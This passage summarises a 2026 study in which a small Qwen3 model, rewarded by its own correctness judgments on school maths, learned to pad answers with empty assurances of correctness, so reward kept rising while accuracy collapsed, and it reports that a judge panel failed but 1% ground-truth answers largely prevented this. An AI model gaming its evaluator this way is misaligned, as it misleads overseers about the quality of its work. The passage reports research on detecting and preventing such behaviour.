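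Models can also learn to exploit a judge. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school maths problems. The reward was the model's own judgment of whether each answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to pad its answers with empty assurances that they were correct, which made the judge more likely to approve them. Using a panel of four judges did not prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented it.
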